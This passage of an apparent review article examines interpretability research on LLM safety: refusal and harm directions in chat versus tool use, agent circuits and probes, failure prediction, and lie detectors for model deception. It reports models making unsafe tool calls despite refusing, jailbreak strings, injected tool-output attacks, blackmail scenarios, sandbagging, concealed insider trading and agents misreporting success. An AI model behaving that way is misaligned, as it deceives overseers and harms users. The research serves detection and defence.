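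Harm can clearly still be decoded when the model has tools, and a readout fitted on chat keeps much of its accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B loses the most accuracy, but its chat direction still ranks a harmful tool request above a benign one 81% of the time, even though the cosine between its chat and tool directions is only 0.22. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so 0.22 is more overlap than chance would typically produce. Even a small overlap can be enough to separate harmful from benign requests if little else makes the scores vary along that direction.

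Rodríguez and colleagues compared requests with the same harm score in chat and with tools. For each setting, they plotted the probability of refusal against the harm score and defined the model's *refusal threshold* as the score at which that probability reached 50%. The threshold was higher with tools in every model. With tools, it fell within the range of scores that harmful requests received. In chat, it fell below that range in five of the eight models, so those models refused nearly all harmful requests.

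To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses with probability σ(2(s − τ)), where s is the harm score and the threshold τ is −2 in chat and 1.5 with tools. At s = 1, the model refuses 99.8% of the time in chat and 27% with tools. At s = 4, it almost always refuses in both. In the real data, the gap was also widest at low harm scores. Refusal rates for the lowest-scoring third of requests differed by 43 to 98 percentage points.

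These thresholds show that requests with equal harm scores get different treatment, but not that the score causes the refusal in either setting.

### The cross-ablation test

The low cosines suggest that different parts of the network may produce the harm signal in the two settings. Rodríguez and colleagues looked for them among the MLP neurons of four consecutive late layers. A neuron with activation a adds a·o to the residual stream, where o is its fixed output vector, so its contribution to the harm score is

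s = a (o · r)

with r a harm direction computed from both settings together. Averaging s over harmful requests and subtracting its average over benign ones gives Δs, the neuron's share in telling them apart. Since o and r are the same in both settings, only the neuron's activity can make Δs differ. The ranking of neurons by Δs was very stable within a setting, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between separate halves of the data in the seven dense models (all except gpt-oss-20b). Between chat and tools the correlation was only 0.11 to 0.45.

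They then picked the neurons whose |Δs| with tools most exceeded their |Δs| in chat, and an equal number with the largest difference in the other direction. On new requests, they fixed each chosen neuron at its average activation for benign requests and measured how far the harm score at the last layer fell. If the model uses the same neurons in both settings, fixing either set should lower the score by a similar amount in each. If it uses different neurons, fixing each set should lower the score most in the setting for which that set was picked.

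The second pattern held in all seven dense models whenever the sets had at least 800 neurons. With 8,000 neurons, the advantage of a setting's own neurons averaged 0.31 to 1.58 standard deviations (across requests) with tools and 0.73 to 2.48 in chat. In Qwen3-8B, though, both effects appeared together for only half of the requests.

Removing any large set of active neurons, thousands in this case, could disrupt the harm score. As a control, the researchers removed a random set with the same distribution over layers and the same overall contribution to the score. Removing the selected neurons disrupted the score more than removing the random ones in every dense model. However, the researchers drew only one random set, and because they matched it to the tool neurons, it is a weaker control for the chat neurons.

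Part of the result also follows from the selection, because neurons chosen for contributing more with tools should matter more with tools. The experiment also shows that the effect holds on new requests and persists through the later layers. However, it measured the harm score rather than refusal, so it does not show that these neurons determine whether the model acts. The pattern also did not hold consistently for attention heads or for gpt-oss-20b, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts.

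An optimised attack string also broke refusal more easily when the model had tools. Within 40 search steps, the attack succeeded on 92% of requests when Qwen3-8B had tools and on 25% in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues tested only 8 to 12 requests per model.

### Conditioned divergence

For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 matched prompts, half harmful and half benign, about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request comes in three versions: one for chat, one for a model with tools, and one for a model with tools under extra pressure, such as a claim that the user has override access. They used twenty fixed rules to check the model's commands for forbidden actions, for example retrieving a patient record with the option for protected data switched on.

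Their main measure counts only the requests that the model refused in chat. If T_R is that set and m is one of the two tool versions,

conditioned divergence = |{t ∈ T_R : the model makes an unsafe call on version m of t}| / |T_R|

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools and was under no extra pressure, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of 52%. The other four models ranged from 10% to 29%. Pressure raised the figure to 66% for Qwen3-14B and from 29% to 35% for Mistral 7B, but did not raise it for the other three.

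In some cases the model refused and acted in the same turn. When asked to "quietly pull" a patient's record without an access request, Gemma 3 27B wrote that it could not do so and that this would violate the patient's privacy, but it also issued the command to retrieve the record, including protected data.

Counting only requests that a model refused in chat keeps it from scoring badly just because it refuses little, but it does not make the models fully comparable. Mistral refused only 44% of the harmful requests, presumably the most blatant ones, so its divergence is measured on a different and perhaps easier set. A model can also score well by rarely using tools. Command R 7B had the lowest divergence, at 10%, but it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

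A system prompt with explicit safety rules reduced divergence in every model. Divergence fell from 25% under a neutral prompt to 3% in Gemma, but was still 39% in Qwen, down from 63%.

### Restoring the signal

Gupta and colleagues then computed what they call a refusal direction from the chat versions by subtracting the average activation for benign requests from that for harmful ones. On harmful requests, the score along this direction was lower with tools than in chat in four of the five models and hardly changed in the fifth, Llama-3.1-70B. Among prompts with tools, a lower score predicted an unsafe call in every model, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86.

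If the lower score causes the unsafe calls, restoring it should prevent them. The researchers tested this by patching one layer in each run with tools. They replaced the activation's score along the direction with the score from the matching chat prompt and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

| Model | Conditioned divergence | Unsafe calls that patching prevented | Share that became safe calls | Calls still unsafe after patching | Chat refusal, before → after ablation |
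|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 24% | 9% | 89% | 78% → 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 20% | 6% | 93% | 49% → 33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23% | 13% | 3% | 96% | 71% → 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 90% | 3% | 80% | 66% → 100% |
| Command R 7B | 10% | 34% | 6% | 92% | 68% → 33% |

Patching prevented 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, though the Gemma figure is based on only about 40 unsafe calls. In every model, most of the prevented calls were cases where the model stopped calling tools entirely, and at least 80% of the remaining calls were unsafe. The direction seems to affect whether the model acts more than how safely it acts.

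Steering had the same weakness. In Mistral and Llama, adding enough of the direction to stop nearly all unsafe calls also stopped about nine in ten benign ones. Adding a small amount worked better in Mistral, cutting unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful prompts without changing benign tool use.

### Why ablation failed in Qwen and Gemma

The last column of the table is a test in plain chat, where Arditi and colleagues' result should hold. Removing the direction did reduce refusal in Command R, Mistral and, more weakly, Llama. In Qwen and Gemma it *increased* refusal. Removing a random direction from Qwen left its refusal rate unchanged at 78%, so general damage from the procedure is not the explanation. (In Gemma, removing the original direction produced gibberish, so the figure in the table is for a version from which the researchers had first removed the component along the model's average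 activation.)

The 2024 finding appears to fail here, possibly because Gupta and colleagues chose their directions by a different rule. They used the layer between 35% and 85% of the network's depth where the average activations for harmful and benign prompts were furthest apart. Activations tend to grow with depth, so this rule favours late layers, and it chose layers at 81% to 84% of the depth in all five models. Arditi and colleagues' rule excludes all of these layers. It selected layer 25 of 80 in Llama-3 70B, whereas Gupta and colleagues used layer 67 in the similar Llama-3.1-70B.

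Four of the five directions also fail the test that ablation should barely change the model's predictions on harmless prompts. The limit for KL divergence is 0.1, and only Command R was below it, at 0.04. Qwen's was 1.59 and Gemma's 11.34. Ablating such a direction changes much besides refusal, so the resulting refusal rate is weak evidence about whether there is a direction that mainly affects refusal.

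One may well exist for Qwen, since 4 of the 21 layers that Gupta and colleagues considered pass the KL test, compared with none of the 32 they considered for Gemma. That makes Gemma the better candidate for a real exception, although they looked at only one token position and left out the first third of the layers.

### Can the two studies be reconciled?

Both papers built their signal the same way, by subtracting activations on benign requests from activations on harmful ones at the last token before the reply, but they seem to disagree about how tools affect it. Gupta and colleagues call it a refusal signal and conclude that tools weaken it. Rodríguez and colleagues call it a harm direction and conclude that it survives but that the model converts it into refusal differently. They use "refusal direction" for the contrast between harmful requests that the model refused and those it answered.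 They could not compute that contrast reliably for chat in six of their eight models, because those models refused too consistently.

Gupta and colleagues report the *level* of the score on harmful requests, while Rodríguez and colleagues report AUROC, which measures the *separation* between harmful and benign requests. If every score drops by 1.5, as in the first section's table, the level falls but the AUROC stays the same. Rodríguez and colleagues also found a drop in level. In their dense models, 81% to 100% of requests scored lower with tools than in chat.

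They also checked whether this drop is related to harm. They measured the shift from chat to tools along 400 random directions in each model, in units of the normal spread along each direction. The shift along the harm direction ranked between the 26th and 60th percentile, so it was not unusual. Tools appear to shift the whole activation, which changes the harm score too. Gupta and colleagues used random directions as a control for ablation but report no such control for the drop. They also don't report whether the score fell on benign requests, as it would under a general shift.

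The patching results fit this reading. If the model's threshold were the same in both settings and only the score had fallen, restoring the score should restore most refusals. In four of the five models it restored few. A higher threshold with tools would explain this, because a score high enough for refusal in chat would then be too low. The clearest case is Llama-3.1-70B, the only model in both studies. In Gupta and colleagues' data, its score did not fall with tools, yet it made unsafe calls on 23% of the requests it had refused in chat. The two teams also found similar cosines between its chat and tool directions, 0.21 and 0.26, on entirely different prompts.

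However, patching does not prove that the threshold moved. Gupta and colleagues changed one direction at one layer, so late that less than a fifth of the network could act on the change. If refusal occupies a cone of several dimensions, activation along the other dimensions may have stayed low.

A subtler worry concerns the harm directions themselves. When a model refuses nearly every harmful request, a contrast between harmful and benign requests captures refusal along with harm. With tools the model refuses less, so the contrast contains less refusal, and the direction would turn even if the model represented harm in exactly the same way. If h is the part due to harm, v the part due to refusal and p the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, the direction is roughly

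d = h + p v

assuming that the model refuses no benign requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, p is 0.94 in chat and 0.10 with tools. If h and v are at right angles, this change alone could lower the cosine to 0.59 at most, whatever their lengths, and the measured value is 0.22. For Gemma-4-12B, where p changes only from 0.94 to 0.78, it could hardly lower the cosine below 1, and the measured value is 0.25. Something other than the amount of refusal must therefore differ between the two settings.

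Gupta and colleagues changed the wording of the request along with the tools. Their tool versions ask the model to use a particular tool, while the chat versions mention none, so they say they cannot attribute the failures to the tools themselves. Rodríguez and colleagues kept the request fixed and separated the visible tools from the instruction to use them, so their study is better evidence that tools alone reduce refusal. But their comparison of the model's internals uses only plain chat and the condition with the instruction, so it also mixes tools with wording. Both studies mostly score a single reply. The next section covers agents that act over many steps.

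An experiment could test whether a lower harm score or a higher threshold for refusal explains the result by repeating the patching on Rodríguez and colleagues' fixed requests at an earlier layer, with a direction that passes the KL test. It would also patch random directions and record the scores of benign requests. If patching the harm score to its chat value restored most refusals and patching random directions did not, the lower score would be the main cause. If refusals stayed rare after the harm score was patched, the evidence for a higher threshold would be much stronger.

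## Circuits and probes in agents that act over many steps

An agent may take dozens of steps, and each action changes what the model reads next. Circuits are hard to find here, and probes that seem to predict an action may actually detect something else. The best-known circuit in a language model is a useful comparison because it still worked after a prompt change that should have broken it.

### A circuit that outlived its explanation

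In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads and described a simple algorithm: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the remaining name.

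At the second "John", some attention heads detect that the name has appeared before. Inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then copy the name that still receives attention.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts on which this algorithm should fail. One variant inserts "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names appear twice and the algorithm has no name left to output. Another mentions Mary three times. The table shows the average logit difference, the natural logarithm of the odds of "Mary" over "John".

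| Prompt | Whole model | Original circuit alone | Circuit found on this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Mary named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

GPT-2 still preferred "Mary" when both names appeared twice, by odds of about eight to one. The original circuit did better alone than the whole model did, but this was an artefact of the test. To run a circuit alone, researchers replace every connection outside it with its average value. The original circuit's only connection into the duplicate-detecting heads came from the second "John", so those heads could not respond to the second "Mary". They always suppressed "John", which gives the right answer on every variant. In the whole model, several of these heads divide their attention between the two repeated names.

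Nainani and colleagues then repeated the original search on each variant. They found the same 26 heads with the same functions, and the original 110 connections plus 10 new ones from each extra "Mary". The heads and their roles transferred to the new prompts, but the explanation of what they compute together did not. That explanation also includes no rule for choosing between two repeated names. The model seems to choose partly through an early head that attends mostly to whichever name came first.

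### Why activation patching needs matched pairs

Nainani's team could compare prompts in this detail because the prompts differed by only a few words. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, depends on such matched pairs. If two prompts differ only in whether they mention the "Eiffel Tower" or the "Colosseum", any effect of patching must come from the landmark. When the prompts also differ in topic, length and history, the copied activation carries all those differences, and the same position in each prompt may hold unrelated words.

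In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct browse live websites. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a summary of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions. The instructions told the model to choose from the list, but in 32.6% of 2,071 actions it named a page element that was not on it. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax, it tried to type into an unlisted search box when it could have clicked "Shop". Many of the invented elements had names like "Search", "Find" or "Explore", which would have suited the model's plan if the page had offered them.

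The dataset contains many valid and invalid actions, but they come from different pages, tasks and histories, so Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched pairs. They took steps at which the model had chosen a valid action, deleted that action from the list and ran the model again. The model invented an element in only 38% of cases. Just one step later, the model chose the same action in both runs in only 28% of pairs, and the pages it had reached shared about half of their combined vocabulary. A researcher would therefore learn very little from swapping activations between later steps of two such runs.

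Although divergence rules out comparing whole trajectories by patching, researchers can still compare single decisions within them. They can stop at any recorded step, edit one item while keeping the history otherwise fixed, and compare the two versions of that decision. The cases in which deleting an action caused an error are already close to matched pairs, except that the deletion shifts the position of later tokens.

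Knowing which item to edit is harder. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before. When Aghzal's team corrupted the action list with random noise, the model could recover the element from its own history. An experiment that edits only the list would miss this second source, and the source that matters may change from step to step.

### What fixed the web agent's errors

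Aghzal and colleagues studied cases where the model had invented a "Search" element. They corrupted activations with noise and then restored them one at a time, because this method requires no second prompt. Corrupting the action list reduced the average probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with 0.67 when they corrupted the task description. Restoring the residual stream at layer 27 raised that probability by 0.36. But layer 27 is the model's last layer, so if the restored activation is at the position that predicts the word, the recovery is automatic and does not show where the model chose "Search".

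Changing individual components did not help much either. ZhongXiang Sun and colleagues had earlier reduced hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents by strengthening attention heads and weakening MLPs. Aghzal's team tried more than 40 combinations of such changes. The best one tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the MLP output in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of the invented actions but made 2.4% of the valid ones invalid. At the dataset's error rate, that would reduce invalid actions from 32.6% to about 31.3% of all actions.

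A linear probe predicted the errors much better. Applied at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe predicted whether the model would invent an element with an AUC of 0.80 on held-out episodes. Steering along a probe direction also worked, but it worked best later, just before the model wrote the part of the action that identifies the element.

| Where and how steering was applied | Invented actions corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
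|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, layer 18 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Just before the element's identifier, layer 17 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| The same vector with a new list format | 58.1% | 7.0% |

By that later point, the model has already written a one-sentence plan and begun its action. The prediction AUC of 0.80 therefore comes from an earlier point than the 85% correction rate, and steering at that earlier point corrects fewer than half of the errors.

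Aghzal and colleagues changed the format only slightly, from a list in JSON (a common data format) to a numbered list, and kept the tasks and element identifiers the same. The probes became much less accurate, and the share of errors that steering corrected fell by 27 percentage points. If the model made errors equally often in both formats, steering would leave about 9% of all actions invalid in the original format and 18% in the new one.

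These estimates are rough. The intervention corrected 35 of 41 errors in the original format and 18 of 31 in the new one, and the 85% is the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength. Doubling the strength corrected no errors and spoiled 97% of valid actions. An action counts as "corrected" if it exists on the page, even if it does nothing for the task.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the direction is entangled with the format. It must represent more than format, since it still corrected more than half of the errors. The model also had to write its answer in the new format, so the vector acted at a different point in different text. Training the probe on several formats would be an obvious next step, because training on only one does nothing to make the direction independent of that format.

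### One verb that switches tool calls on and off

Researchers can make matched pairs from long prompts if they find the right word to change. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) changed the verb in coding requests. Qwen3-8B usually calls a tool when told to "write" a function, but usually answers in text when told to "discuss" the same function. The rest of the prompt, including several hundred tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, stays the same. They kept 500 pairs in which changing the verb changed whether the model called a tool.

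Qwen3 begins every tool call with a special marker, so its first token shows whether it has chosen to call a tool. Patching the layer 24 activation at the end of the prompt from a "write" run into the matching "discuss" run produced a tool call every time. Gong and colleagues averaged the difference between the "write" and "discuss" activations over 300 pairs to get a tool-call vector, which they then tested in other settings.

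| Setting | Calls prevented by subtracting the vector | Calls produced by adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding prompts with one verb changed | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database and email prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Requests with no verb telling the model to act | 93.1% | not reported |
| Recorded customer-service runs | 36.7% | 70.0% |

The last row is the most relevant to agents. Its runs came from a telecom benchmark and had 5,000 to 16,000 tokens of context, at least 16 tools and a history of earlier calls. Gong and colleagues intervened at single decision points and left the text unchanged, which avoids the problem of diverging runs. Across seven models, the average of the two success rates in these runs ranged from 48% to 85%. Random vectors of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions, so the coding vector kept some of its causal role.

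Adding the vector raised the logit of the tool-call marker by 7.4 on the coding prompts and by 19.4 in the customer-service runs, yet it changed fewer decisions in the customer-service runs. The failures to produce a call are therefore not explained by the vector being too weak for long contexts. Presumably many of the customer-service decisions were much further from a tool call to begin with. The coding pairs contain only decisions that one verb can reverse, so they may overstate how easily the vector controls ordinary decisions.

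Whether the model calls a tool also depends on the template in the prompt that shows how to format a call. For requests with a neutral verb, the probability of a call was 0.85 with the full prompt, less than one in a million without the template, and close to 1 with the template as the only instructions. Gong and colleagues conclude that the template creates a strong tendency to call tools and that verbs like "discuss" suppress it. Their vector mostly measures the absence of this suppression. It concerns only whether the model starts a call, not which tool it picks or whether the call is sensible.

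### Probes that read the situation

Predicting a harmful action is harder than predicting a tool call. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, which Fomin, David and LeVi presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports three attempts to find an internal signal of harm before the model acts. All three looked promising at first, but not under a stricter check.

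The first attempt used a direction that perfectly separates a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original model (AUC 1.000). But its score never crossed the alarm threshold in 143 contexts recorded just before the assistant's turn, or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action that the researchers had begun for it. If those 342 cases were independent, the true detection rate is very likely below 1%.

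The perfect AUC means that the probe can tell which model produced an activation. Fine-tuning may change many things about a model, and any of them could distinguish the two versions without predicting what either will do next. The absence of alarms shows that this readout and threshold fail, but the activations may still contain a warning. Testing for one would require training a new probe on the contexts themselves.

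For the second attempt, Fomin and colleagues wrote the start of an unsafe reply for Llama-3.1-8B and trained probes at the last token of that text. The probes identified the prompt's topic area almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUC of only 0.801, and its accuracy was 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Training a probe on one topic area and testing it on another gave no benefit in five of the six combinations.

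An AUC of 0.8 can arise without any information about the particular case. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example in which a coding agent attempts two tasks ten times each, failing once on the easy one and nine times on the hard one. Suppose a predictor ignores the attempts and gives each one its task's failure rate. Of all the pairs that match a failed attempt with a successful one, 81% take the failure from the hard task and the success from the easy one, which the predictor ranks correctly. Another 18% come from a single task and are ties, which count half:

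AUROC = 0.81 + ½ × 0.18 = 0.90

Within either task, the predictor's AUROC is exactly 0.5. A probe that recognises topics can score well in the same way if the model behaves badly more often on some topics than on others. The poor transfer between topic areas suggests that topic recognition accounts for much of the 0.801.

In their third attempt, Fomin and colleagues used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where an agent can use a tool to commit blackmail. The scores along these directions made sense as descriptions of emotion. To check whether the scores also predicted blackmail, the researchers compared two prompts that were identical up to a certain point. Before that point, the model's internal states were indistinguishable.

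This must be true, because later text cannot change earlier activations. The check is still useful because it limits how we can interpret a probe's prediction. At a point that two runs share, a probe can at best estimate how often harm follows from such a situation. It can't predict which version of the next message will arrive or which of several possible replies the model will sample.

They also steered the model with directions for unrelated subjects, such as cats, weather, sports and geography. The effect of the emotion directions looked less specific by comparison. Gong and colleagues used random vectors as their control, which is an easier test to pass because a direction the model has learned may disturb its behaviour more than an arbitrary one of the same length. Fomin and colleagues want a proposed monitor to work on new scenarios and actions, and to have effects that differ from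 those of unrelated concepts.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

The task-difficulty problem affects much of the work on predicting whether an agent will fail. For example, *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.86 and 0.81 for predicting failure in two models after one round of a text-based crafting game. Such high scores this early could mean that the model is already going wrong, or just that the task is hard.

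Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues separated the two explanations with datasets in which the same agent tries each task repeatedly. When they pooled all the runs, more than 99.93% of the comparisons used to compute the AUROC were between runs from different tasks or different models. A predictor that used only each task's difficulty scored up to 0.945. Within a task, early predictors, including probes on the model's activations, scored only 0.50 to 0.55. The signal was stronger later in a run and in weaker agents. The researchers estimate that stopping runs early becomes worthwhile only when the AUROC within a task reaches about 0.84 to 0.93.

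Some of their data came from a more optimistic study, *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), which recorded two open-weight models over 22,714 coding runs and trained probes to predict the state of the program at each step. The probes reached an AUC of up to 0.83 at detecting whether the current code passed its tests, and they worked on a second benchmark without retraining. They also predicted the program's state better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead.

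Silva and colleagues put all runs of each task in either the training data or the test data, so the probes could not simply memorise tasks, but they could still learn what hard tasks have in common. The 25-step figure should also be interpreted cautiously, because the median run had 52 steps but only two edits. If the code stays the same for 25 steps, a probe that reads the code's current state will also predict its later state. Correct predictions in cases where an edit changes the outcome during those steps would be better evidence of foresight.

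The two studies are compatible because one is about the code at a given moment and the other is about how a run will end. But only comparisons within a task can show that a probe has detected something about the current attempt.

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built such comparisons into their tasks. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line of policy, which determines whether the agent may take a particular action. The probe's training data included the same action when it was allowed, so the probe could not succeed by recognising the type of action alone. They also calculated the AUROC only between runs of the same model on the same kind of task.

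Just before the agent issued its command, the probe separated forbidden actions from everything else with an AUROC of 0.94, and from the same actions when they were allowed, with 0.92. This is much better evidence that the probe detects something about the action itself than a pooled score would be. But by then the model had already written out its reasoning, and monitors that read the text scored about 0.95 on the second, harder comparison. Right after the agent read the decisive fact, before it had written a plan, the probe scored only 0.58, which was slightly better than the text monitors but much too weak to act on.

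The probe also missed attacks in a separate benchmark, where attackers hid instructions in tool outputs and signed them with the user's name. Fayyazi and colleagues attribute this to the agent treating the action as authorised. A new probe calibrated on 29 tasks from that benchmark detected the attacks with an AUROC of at least 0.92, so the information was still decodable.

Even a signal that passes these controls may have little influence on what the agent does. *Claim Laundering* (2026) examines agents whose record marks the last step as successful, whether or not it was. Probes on the hidden states distinguished real successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79, which was 0.16 to 0.24 higher than that of the model's own final score. The model's output tended to agree with the record even though its hidden states contained evidence of failure.

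### New mechanisms or unsuitable methods?

Most of these failures can be explained without a new mechanism, because the methods did not measure what a monitor has to detect. A perfect score for telling two models apart is not evidence about what either model will do next, nor does a pooled AUROC show how well a method works on a single attempt. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, also from ICML 2026, similarly finds that activations alone are not enough to mitigate reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) in agents, and adds information about the context of each decision.

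Aghzal and colleagues argue that when an agent invents a page element, the computation behind the error is spread over many components, which would explain why no small set of changes fixed it. But nobody had first found a circuit for this error on short prompts, so the result can't show whether such a circuit fails to transfer to agents. The computation might be just as spread out on a page with three buttons. Researchers could test whether the agent setting spreads it out by finding the components that matter on such a page, then adding a longer list of elements and a history one at a time.

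When a second "Mary" appeared in the prompt, GPT-2's attention heads kept their functions and received extra input. A web agent that finds an element in its history instead of the action list might likewise be using the same copying heads it uses on the list. A researcher who studied only the list would then find an incomplete circuit and might mistake the rest of it for a new mechanism.

The better evidence that models use different components comes from the cross-ablation test in the previous section, but that test covered only single decisions. No one has yet shown that, as a run gets longer, a model switches to a different circuit for the same decision.

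## Lie detectors trained on simple prompts and tested on realistic deception

A lie detector estimates whether a statement the model has already made contradicts what the model believes. This is a narrower task than that of the probes in the last section, which have to predict an action. Confirmed lies are hard to collect, so researchers usually tell a model to lie about simple facts, train a probe on the results, and hope that it also works when the model deceives someone without being told to.

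### From instructed lies to insider trading

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported the best evidence that lie detectors trained on simple prompts can detect realistic deception. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two simple datasets. One pairs scientific facts with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The other consists of short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone. They then tested the probes on responses in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation (*sandbagging*).

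The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

The reported share of deceptive responses caught is less reliable than the AUROCs. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reimplemented the method at the UK's AI Security Institute for *Did you lie?* and could reproduce the published performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the original paper and its code. The probe averages its token scores over each response, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless responses exceed. The released code instead pools the tokens from all these responses and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceed. Correcting this reduced the share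 of deceptive responses caught on a role-play test set from 96% to 73.2%.

The correction may lower the threshold and catch more lies, because averages usually vary less than single tokens. But it can raise the threshold if some short responses score high. Suppose that 98 of 100 harmless responses have 500 tokens each, all scoring near 0, and the other two have five tokens each, all scoring near 5. The short responses supply only 10 of the 49,010 tokens, so the pooled threshold stays near 0 and both trigger false alarms. Limiting false alarms to one response in 100 requires a threshold near 5.

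Instructed lies share something with spontaneous ones. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a fact and a scenario, then asked about the fact. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive. In the spontaneous version, the scenario only gave it an incentive to deceive.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
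|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

Training on instructed lies, the usual practice, transferred less well than training on spontaneous ones. The 0.918 is also the best result from several combinations of token positions. A second kind of probe, which classified answers as fabrications, omissions or honest, correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions when trained on instructed lies.

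Steering transferred better the other way, from instructed prompts to spontaneous scenarios. In spontaneous scenarios where the model had fabricated something, Luikham subtracted a fabrication direction from its activations. The direction from instructed prompts made about 97% of these responses honest, compared with 86% for the direction from spontaneous prompts and 35% for random directions. The number of scenarios was small.

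The most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, but a probe for spontaneous deception at that token had an AUROC of only 0.604. Probes generally worked best on the tokens of the response. This difference in position illustrates the first section's distinction between reading a property and changing it.

Instructed lies also resemble each other across languages. *Rift* (2026) reports that, in models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUC of 1.000. All of these lies were instructed, so the result does not show that the probe would detect lies told for other reasons.

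### Different kinds of lie

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025), a collection of lies that open-weight models produced themselves, to test detectors on a wider range of lies. The lies differ in why the model lies and which belief it contradicts. In many of the benchmark's settings, detectors had a *balanced accuracy* (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed) near 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

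In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested lie detectors on four of the Liars' Bench datasets. Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and dishonest assistant replies. The table shows AUROCs for a logistic probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, at layers 20% and 66% of the way through the model.

| What the model lies about | Early layer | Later layer | Ceiling |
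|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human, when told to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question on biosecurity or cybersecurity | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

To measure the ceiling, Moustafa and colleagues trained a new probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. They applied the probe after a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive. The high ceilings show that activations differ between lies and honest answers within a dataset, but the difference may be specific to that dataset and have little to do with lying.

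In the last row, the original probe performs worse than chance, ranking a false denial of hazardous knowledge as more honest than an honest answer in about 87% of comparisons. Kretschmar's team found a similar result with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, obtaining an AUROC of 0.12 on the same dataset. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication and a safety-driven denial in opposite ways.

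A simpler explanation is that the probe detects which reply the situation calls for. Lampinen and colleagues suspected this of their first truth probe. Safety training discourages models from helping with dangerous tasks, so a false "I don't know" may look more like the expected reply than an honest admission of knowledge does.

Von Klinski and colleagues found that many probes confuse truth with following instructions. They asked Llama 3.3 70B questions such as "What is 7 + 6?", told it to answer in square brackets, and compared a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". Eight of nine earlier probes usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful, with AUROCs of 0.03 to 0.39. The eight included both of Goldowsky-Dill's main designs. The ninth scored 0.956 but ranked answers backwards on other tests. Nobody has checked whether this confusion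 also causes the reversal on Liars' Bench.

Reversals are common. In a lie-detection contest run by EleutherAI, an AI research group, each of the five linear probes showed a statistically significant reversal on at least one new dataset.

Training a separate probe for each kind of lie helps to some extent. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built probes for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration. In 8 of 16 cases, the probe built for a kind of deception ranked among the top three at detecting it. Many probes easily detected several kinds, including evasion and forgery, so the probes also seem to share a general signal. According to the summary of the paper, targeted probes improved detection accuracy by an average of 20% across ten scenarios.

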